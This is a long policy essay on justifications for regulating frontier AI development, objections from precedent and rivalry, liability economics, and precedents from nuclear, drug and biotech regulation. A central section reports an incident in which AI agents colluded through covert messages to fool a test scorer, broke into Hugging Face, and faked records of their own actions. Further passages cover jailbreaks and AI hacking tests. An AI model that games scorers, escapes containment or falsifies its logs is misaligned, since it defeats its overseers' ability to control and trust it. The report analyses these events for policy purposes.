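# Whether Regulating Frontier AI Development Is Justified, and the Problem of Holding Back Alone

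## What is being asked, and the two main objections

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have asked governments to regulate how companies build the most capable AI systems. They fear two threats to public safety. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI model to cause harm. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways the developers cannot stop or correct. Opponents make two main objections. The first is that governments do not usually restrict technological progress and should not start with AI. The second is that a company or country that restrains itself will lose to rivals that do not. American officials who make the second objection are nearly always thinking of China.

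### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The label is relative, so a frontier model from 2023 is far from the frontier now. The UK government's paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit also defined frontier models as general-purpose, meaning able to perform a wide variety of tasks. Its examples were the large language models (systems that learn from enormous amounts of text) behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) contrasts frontier models with fairly simple tools that make predictions from past data to guide decisions in one specific setting. The present dispute does not concern such tools, which would include a program that scores loan applicants.

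A developer begins a new model with pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of data and acquires its basic abilities. This is the slowest and most expensive stage (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026), and it takes vast amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. "Development" here means all of this training, plus running the model inside the company. "Deployment" means releasing the model to others, and "use" is what those people do with it. A developer can release a closed model, which customers can reach only through the company's own service, or an open-weight model, which anyone may download and adapt. Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) compares closed release to ordering a dish in a restaurant and open-weight release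 to getting the recipe.

One reason to regulate the development of AI, and not only the finished product, is that a model can act in the world before anyone sells it. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, according to a company statement reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that prototype. Another reason is that developers use their models to help build the next ones. When AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, the process is known as recursive self-improvement, and much of the alarm of 2026 is about it.

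Few organisations can afford to work at the frontier. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google with its laboratory Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. The best-known Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* lists those three among the companies that US agencies accused in September 2026 of extracting billions of tokens, the units of data that models process, from American models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

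### Regulation, pacing, pause and ban

People in this debate ask for quite different things, and their opponents often answer a demand that nobody in the room has made.

Regulation is the broadest of the four terms and covers any binding rule on how developers work. Such a rule need not limit the pace of development. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals in the US Congress, which include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, and transparency rules.

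Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A government might pace development by limiting how much compute companies may use or how far they may hand AI research over to AI. As ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, requiring companies to delay the release of a finished model is different, because capabilities inside the company keep growing in the meantime.

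A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to some kind of AI development. In December 2026 an American group called Irreplaceable began campaigning for a pause on all frontier development, arguing that Congress moves slowly and needs time to write good law. A ban has no set end. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. The four can't be ranked on a single scale with the ban at the far end, because they also differ in what they cover. Sanders's ban would let developers keep training models that fall short of superintelligence, while Irreplaceable's pause would temporarily stop all frontier development.

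Reports about slowing or stopping AI development often use terms imprecisely. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures in 2025 for a statement against building superintelligence, the AI Safety Newsletter used the word "moratorium" in its report. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A UA.News headline called this a "pause", although Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and Amodei, announcing the delay, had called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

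### From the 2023 letter to the refusal of 2026

The first demand to draw wide attention was an open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, signed by Musk and a number of AI experts. They urged all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, and to develop shared safety protocols, according to Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). The laboratories did not pause. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their dangers. Employees of the leading companies published the next large letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, about a week after the Hugging Face disclosure. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing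 automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication, and Fortune (2026) later put the figure above 1,300. An early tally that thezvi reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share of employees who signed at roughly one in ten at Anthropic, one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google DeepMind. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

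By September some of the same people wanted an actual slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, citing the start of recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in as his reasons. Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the same day that they shared his concerns. On 30 November Amodei asked that the US government have the power to halt work on dangerous models. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported.

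The US government refused. Four days before Amodei's September essay came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the administration's dealings with China on AI, said "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not, and if they pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". His remark became the shortest statement of the official view. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* set it against the laboratories' warnings, while Bloomberg took it to be aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

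President Trump replied to Amodei's essay on 13 September. He allowed that "we can put guardrails" but named none, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were predicting things that would not happen. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". A day later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the worried executives to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. WYSO's *Trump downplays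 calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports all of these statements. On 15 September Johnson went a little further and said that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

The Trump administration does accept some controls on AI. In early summer Trump signed an order that set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. His officials then intervened quite forcefully in deployment. Nolan describes how Anthropic withdrew two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and how OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. In late September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. That month Trump and President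 Xi Jinping of China also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. But the administration has not accepted any duty to slow down, and the talks with China carry no such commitment, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported. Congress may take a different position once the Democrats, who won both houses in November, take control in January 2027, though Associated Press found no consensus yet on what a law should contain.

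### The objections as premises

The officials' remarks contain two separate arguments. Later sections test each premise of both.

Johnson gave a version of the first when he said that "we need to handle this new technology like we have others in the past" and should not smother American innovation, in remarks that appear in TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Spelled out, the objection from precedent is:

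1. Governments do not usually restrict technical progress.
2. Regulating AI development restricts technical progress.
3. AI gives no sufficient reason for an exception.

Therefore governments should not regulate AI development.

Because of the word "usually", premises 1 and 2 by themselves would show only that regulating AI development is unusual, and governments do unusual things fairly often. To conclude that regulation is wrong, an opponent also needs premise 3 and a mostly unstated assumption that a government must give a special reason for departing from custom. Supporters of regulation offer the danger to the public as that reason.

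The objection from rivals is:

1. Restraint slows whoever practises it.
2. Rivals will not slow down.
3. Rivals will then take the lead.
4. A rival's lead is worse than the risk that restraint avoids.

Therefore a company or country should not hold back.

The first three premises are predictions. ChinaTalk describes them as a common intuition that if the United States slows down, China will continue at about the same rate until it takes the lead, but its author disputes this. The fourth is a judgement about which of two bad outcomes is worse, and Bessent's "nothing else matters" expresses it about as strongly as possible. China is the rival usually named, but the argument also applies to any state with the money and energy to run large data centres, and Saudi Arabia is another candidate. The two objections are independent. The objection from precedent would still apply if there were a single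 world government with no rivals, and the objection from rivals doesn't depend on how often governments restrict new technologies.

Companies reason about each other as countries do. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that each company, and each country, is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Bessent believes something close to this, but the employees concluded from it that governments should build the means to slow down together. They were distinguishing two kinds of restraint that the objection treats as one. Unilateral restraint means holding back whether or not rivals do, while conditional restraint means holding back only if, or only for as long as, rivals verifiably do so too. The objection to unilateral restraint requires premise 2 to be true only of rivals left to themselves. An opponent of conditional restraint must also show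 either that rivals would refuse to slow down even in exchange for the same restraint from the other side, or that nobody could tell whether they had kept their word.

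## The public-safety case for regulating development

The case for regulating how companies develop frontier AI, and not only what people do with it afterwards, runs roughly like this:

1. Some frontier models have, or will soon have, capabilities that could do severe harm to the public.
2. Developers cannot reliably foresee those capabilities, prevent their misuse or keep them from spreading.
3. Most of the harm would fall on outsiders, and neither customers nor courts would make the developer pay for all of it.
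4. Developers will therefore take less care than the public would want, unless a government requires more.

Someone could accept all four steps and still oppose a particular law, because it would delay useful products too long or because rivals would ignore it. But if the steps fail, there is little reason to discuss such a law.

### Three problems, in 2023 and now

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest early statement of steps 1 and 2. Its contributors worked at universities and nonprofits as well as at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but did not write on their employers' behalf. They were concerned with models that could do severe harm, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power or evading human control. They did not think the models of 2023 could do these things. They wanted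 rules to cover models that might have these abilities, because nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has tested it.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" calls its first problem "unexpected capabilities". Developers can predict fairly well how a model's overall error rate will fall as they add compute and data, but not which skills it will gain. Skills as different as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi had seemed to appear quite suddenly as models grew. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task. A model can also become more capable after release, when users find better ways of prompting it, connect it to other software or train it further on their own data.

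Researchers already disputed the claim about sudden jumps in 2023, and the evidence since then supports a slightly different one, that hacking ability can grow without sudden jumps and still outpace expert forecasts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks how long a hacking task a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and it has since found that newer models beat that trend too. AISI underestimated the pace each time, despite having better access to these models than almost anyone outside the companies. It also regards hacking ability as a by-product of general gains in autonomy,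 reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so developers who improve a model's programming may also improve its hacking.

The second problem was deployment safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model lacks the context to separate these from harmless ones. Anderljung and colleagues noted that the same copywriting skill can serve a company's internal newsletter or a propagandist. Determined users also find ways around the refusals, and later testing supports this. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, and all of them were still vulnerable to jailbreaks, or techniques for overriding a model's safeguards (summarised in MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*, 2025). Two months later AISI published an automated method for producing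 jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. There has also been some progress on safeguards. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, though it may not remain so if someone trains the model further.

The third problem was proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, which meant that many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Capabilities also spread by copying. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it planned to share the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only with approved researchers, but within about a week people had posted them on several websites. A month later, a Stanford team spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by training LLaMA on the outputs of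 an OpenAI model. More commonly, other developers matched a new result within one to two years.

The gap now looks shorter than that, at least in hacking. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large gains two closed models made in April 2026.

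Proliferation complicates the case for regulation. If anyone will be able to download a capability in six months, a rule that binds only the leading developers may gain only six months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* explains AISI's view that this delay is still worthwhile, because defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use the time to find and repair weaknesses. Because nobody can recall published weights, a rule about an open-weight model will not do much unless it takes effect before release.

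Anderljung and colleagues concluded from the three problems together that regulation should cover development, release and the period after release. Rules for particular uses, such as policing or power stations, would miss criminals and hostile governments, which are unlikely to register with a regulator. They thought self-regulation by companies was a good first step but probably not sufficient. They proposed that governments help to set safety standards, obtain information about what developers are doing, and gain enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. They also worried about overregulation and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to put into law.

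### Why a careful company might still spend too little

Companies have reasons to avoid disasters. A serious disaster would drive away customers and staff, and it could harm executives along with everyone else. The economic argument for regulation is that these reasons are too weak when the possible harm is much larger than the company's value.

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity, such as the damage from factory smoke. Liability is one standard legal remedy. If the factory has to pay for all the damage it does, its owners will weigh that damage as if it were their own. The remedy fails if the factory can't pay. A company can lose no more than it is worth, and its shareholders can lose no more than they put in. In the 1980s the economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof" problem, named for defendants who don't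 have the money to pay a court's judgment. He showed that such defendants tend to take too little care, because they don't pay for harm beyond the value of their assets.

Suppose a company is worth V and a disaster would do harm H, which is larger than V. A precaution costs c a year and reduces the yearly chance of the disaster by d. The public gains if d × H is greater than c, but the company gains only if d × V is greater than c. When c falls between d × V and d × H, the precaution is worth taking but the company will not take it.

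Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company is worth $100 billion, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the company can spend $1 billion to cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The spending would reduce society's expected harm by 0.0005 × $10 trillion, or $5 billion, five times the cost. It would reduce the company's own expected loss by only 0.0005 × $100 billion, or $50 million, a twentieth of the cost, so the company does not spend the money. Managers who are neither wicked nor short-sighted could make this decision, and a shareholder who cared only about returns would want them to.

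The result depends on the numbers assumed. A company would have to be worth $2 trillion before the precaution paid for itself, so a very large company has better incentives than a small one. This assumes that a court would certainly take everything the company has. If the victims had only a one-in-five chance of winning, the benefit to the $100 billion company would fall to $10 million. If the precaution reduced the yearly chance by less than 0.01 percentage points, it would not be worth $1 billion to society either.

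Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI disaster nearly that precisely. The example therefore shows that the company's incentives fall short, but not by how much, so a government cannot use it to decide how much safety work to demand. The example also leaves out whatever the public loses if the precaution delays useful products.

Insurance does not fill the gap by itself, because a company has little reason to buy cover for losses it would never have to pay. A government could make insurance compulsory, which would help with medium-sized harms, but probably no insurer would cover a $10 trillion loss.

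### Suing afterwards or regulating beforehand

Shavell also proposed four criteria for choosing between liability, which applies after harm occurs, and safety regulation, which applies before. They are useful here because they do not all favor the same approach.

One criterion for choosing between liability and regulation is who knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it. If the company does, liability has the advantage because it leaves the decisions to the better-informed party. AI developers know more about their models than any official does, but their advantage is smaller than in most industries because they are often unsure what their own models can do or are doing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Governments can also learn about models themselves,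 as AISI has done by testing major American models before their release.

Liability also costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to be paid every year. This matters less when there are only a handful of frontier developers to supervise.

The other two criteria favour regulation. One is whether the developer could pay for the full harm, which it could not do for the largest AI risks. The other is whether the developer might avoid being sued. Somebody who attacks a hospital with a downloaded model leaves no record with the developer. The hospital may never learn which model the attacker used, and a court may well hold the attacker alone responsible.

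Together, the criteria best support prior rules for AI where the damage could exceed the developer's assets or where nobody could trace it to the developer. Liability may be adequate for other harms, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, where the client can find the company and the company can pay. Shavell thought it often makes sense to use liability and prior rules together, and nothing about AI suggests otherwise.

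### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until 2026, supporters of regulation had to argue about loss of control mostly from theory and laboratory experiments. The July break-in gave them a real and unusually well-documented case. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the nonprofit evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days in all. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not pay them, apart from giving them free use of its models, but it could remove confidential details from the report.

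OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The people who built the test estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but around 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and worked together to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 then joined in attacking Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

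METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly took part, although their written reasoning showed they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes METR found were small trials.

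The break-in was an externality, since OpenAI ran the test and another company was attacked. The unreleased prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents, so the incident arose almost entirely from development. The faked records matter for liability because a court will have to rely on such records to find out what an AI system did.

The case is weaker as evidence about catastrophe. The agents were trying to get a passing score. METR found no sign that they wanted power or meant to hurt anyone, and they never found a general way to cheat during the period it studied. By agreement with OpenAI, METR did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. A few agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without the usual filters against hacking. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many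 of the actions.

The investigation also has an odd weakness. Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. They admit they could not rule out that it misled them, particularly because agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack.

The July break-in was one of many cases of AI agents misbehaving. METR had earlier documented dozens across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the United Nations that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government agency in June. AISI disclosed that while it was comparing two simulated networks, in 122 runs with seven models, agents took sustained and unauthorised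 action against real people and organisations. The AISI case should trouble supporters of regulation a little, because it shows that a government's own specialists can fail to contain the models they are testing.

The UN's scientific panel on AI says that whether this amounted to loss of control depends on whether humans can reliably direct, constrain and stop the system. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that the three conditions for losing control of AI had now come together outside the laboratory. The agents had the wrong goal, were able to pursue it and were in a setting that let them do so. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports the panel's view that the attack's eventual end does not guarantee that people can reliably control agents today.

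The July incident partly met the panel's standard. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for days, and they compromised some of OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face had shut them out on 13 July. But once OpenAI's staff knew what was happening, they were able to switch the prototype off. A real catastrophe would require the agents to reach a point where staff could no longer do that. The investigation includes no estimate of how likely that is.

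### How far attack skills have come

The July agents attacked a company while trying to pass a test, whereas AISI has studied what models can do when told to attack. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a company that does sensitive commercial research, and reported the results on 1 December. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had stronger protections than AISI's earlier ones, and its builders had not planted a way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

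Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, with no human help, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that a model first completed an attack on a small and weakly defended network only in April. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A thousand such runs would cost $168,000, perhaps the annual pay of one or two skilled security specialists.

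Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and some common protections were missing. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He also expected open-weight models with comparable skills during 2027.

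Even so, breaking into one company is not a catastrophe. To cause one, an attacker would have to obtain a model without working safeguards, use it against many targets or a vital one, and do damage faster than people could repair it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker do this. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC thinks a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure using AI-powered malicious software is highly likely by 2028. (Ransomware locks up a victim's data until somebody pays.) Such an attack could be very bad and still fall well short of the $10 trillion disaster in the example above.

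Biological weapons are a more obvious route to mass death, but the public evidence on them is thinner. According to MLex, AISI found that frontier models now far surpass experts with doctorates in some aspects of chemistry and biology. This makes expert advice easier to get, but it does not show that an amateur with a chatbot could obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence more broadly. More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. It came out in February, before the break-in and the Zero Energy test. It sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and the broader effects of widespread use. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* highlights that there was not yet enough data to establish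 whether AI had helped attackers or defenders more.

On self-regulation, an update published before the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that the number of companies with a framework for managing AI risks had more than doubled in 2025, but that it remained uncertain how well the frameworks worked, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The 2026 report contains no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, so people who cite it as a call for regulation are drawing their own conclusion.

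### The reply that AI is a normal technology

The most serious opponents of this case agree that AI is powerful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both appear in the long author list of Bengio and colleagues, accept that it may matter as much as electricity did. But they regard it as a normal technology, meaning a tool that people can and should keep under their control, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

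Much of their argument is about speed. Inventing a better AI method, building products with it and getting organisations to use them are separate steps, and the last usually takes decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, for instance, still tend to rely on simple statistical tools, partly because complicated ones fail in ways that testing does not catch. On this view, a model, however capable, has no power over the world until somebody connects it to something important, and institutions have time to learn before that happens.

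Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse where attacks arrive. A model drafting an email cannot tell whether the customer is a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can see who sent the message and where its links lead. Their general policy is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They think this is wiser than trying to confine dangerous capabilities to a few approved companies, because that would concentrate power and would fail as soon as one copy of a model leaked.

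They also argue that resilience is useful even if they are wrong about AI being normal, but that drastic controls would make things much worse if it does turn out to be normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor still say that governments can and must regulate dangerous uses as they appear. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. The crash led regulators to introduce new automatic brakes on trading.

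Much of the 2026 evidence supports their view. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, expects many more cyber incidents because AI can exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale, not because it has invented new kinds of attack. Haigh said the tools and standards needed to protect Britain already exist, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Defenders can use the same models, and British pilot schemes have already used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. Even the Hugging Face break-in looks partly like an ordinary engineering failure, because OpenAI wrongly thought it had isolated its agents.

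The argument from slow adoption is weaker. It holds for hospitals and banks, which have good reasons to be careful, but criminals and AI companies using new models internally don't have to wait for procurement approval. In July, the attack on Hugging Face came about three days after the test began, and no outside organisation had adopted anything by then.

Resilience also takes time to build. Horne complained that organisations had been "doing tech on the cheap" for decades, and Haigh now wants them to repair weaknesses within hours. Open-weight models have been trailing closed ones by four to seven months. If defenders need longer than that, and many surely do, they need somebody to hold back the most dangerous capabilities for a while. Supporters of resilience therefore also have reason to want some control over what developers release and when.

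Resilience alone also leaves the externality in place. Every school and local council would have to pay for defences against models whose profits go to the developers. That might still be the cheapest option, since the same defences keep out human hackers, but the developer would have no more reason than before to spend the $1 billion.

The hardest disagreement is about irreversible harm. Share prices recovered after the flash crash and regulators learned from it, but an engineered pandemic or a group of agents that nobody could switch off might not allow a second attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the more extreme scenarios too speculative to justify drastic laws, and neither the July incident nor the December tests refutes that view. But the tests do make it harder to be confident about what models will be unable to do a year from now.

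Their reply is therefore strongest against licences or bans meant to keep advanced AI in a few hands, and much weaker against a duty to isolate models during testing, monitor them as they run and report serious incidents. After this summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, and said that detection after the fact "will not be enough". Narayanan and Kapoor could support such rules without changing their view of what AI is.

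## Whether governments usually leave technology alone

The objection from precedent starts from the claim that governments do not usually restrict technical progress. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what counts as a restriction. A government can restrict research, meaning the experiments by which people learn how to make or do something, or it can restrict building, selling or using the resulting technology. Speed limits, for instance, restrict how people use cars but still allow engineers to study, build and sell very fast ones.

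In AI, research and building together correspond roughly to development, and sale corresponds to deployment. The first two are hard to separate because a developer who trains a frontier model is making a product and running an experiment at the same time.

Governments also vary in how strictly they restrict technology. They may forbid an activity, require permission for it, or refuse to fund it, which stops only the people who need public money. The cases below are American, except for germline editing, which many countries restrict.

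| Case | What the restriction mainly covers | Method | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Sale, and tests on people | Permission | Since 1938 |
| Aircraft | Sale and use | Permission | Since 1926 |
| Civil nuclear power | Building and use | State monopoly, then licences | Since 1946 |
| Recombinant DNA | Research | Voluntary pause, then conditions on funding | Since 1974 |
| Making pathogens more dangerous | Research | Refusal of funding | 2014 to 2017, and since 2025 |
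| Human germline editing | Use | Bans | Varies by country |
| Civil supersonic flight over land | Use | Ban with exceptions | Since 1973 |
| Encryption | Sale abroad | Export licences | 1954 to 2000, much looser since |

### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture for safety, and no law required a test. The next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. Since 1962 companies have also had to show that the drug works, and they need the agency's clearance before testing it on people. Chemists may still invent and study new compounds in the laboratory with few restrictions.

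Aircraft rules are similar. The federal government has certified aircraft as fit to fly since the Air Commerce Act of 1926. An engineer may design almost anything, but even a prototype needs a special certificate before it can fly. Flying is far safer now than it was in 1926, though much of the improvement came from better engines and navigation. Certification does not always work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

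Companies in two large industries thus routinely need approval before they can sell their products, and makers of pesticides and many medical devices face a similar requirement. If the objection from precedent is about selling new technology, its first premise is false.

Congress went much further with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made reactors and their fuel a government monopoly. It also created a legal category, Restricted Data, for information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons. This information was secret from the moment it was created, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone. *Restricting dangerous research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says prosecutions were rare but deterred others. It gives several reasons the secrecy was feasible. A bomb design could save a rival years of experiments, so it was worth keeping secret. Censors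 could recognise a dangerous fact, such as the critical mass of uranium-235. And anyone who learned the secrets still needed enriched material, which takes large, conspicuous plants to make.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, but only under licence. A utility needed a permit to begin construction and then a licence to operate the reactor. This is the clearest example of the American government restricting the building of a civilian technology, and the rules have lasted for more than seventy years.

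How much the licensing harmed the industry is disputed. Jeffrey Heninger, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer economical. Utilities finished many reactors already under way, but no American reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. However, utilities had started cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when electricity demand grew more slowly than they had planned for and borrowing became expensive. Regulation was probably one cause among several.

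### Research on genes and germs

Limits on research itself are rarer, and most of the good examples come from biology. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces one such limit to a summer course in 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told the class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The course's teacher, Robert Pollack, was appalled and contacted her supervisor, Paul Berg, to insist that the work stop. Mertz gave up the experiment.

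By 1974 Berg shared the worry. He and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. As *Trust in Science* describes them, one kind gave self-copying pieces of DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other joined such pieces to DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the pause. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced most of it with rules requiring the strength of containment to match the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then turned the rules into guidelines. They still bind every institution that takes NIH money, according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Companies without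 NIH money complied voluntarily.

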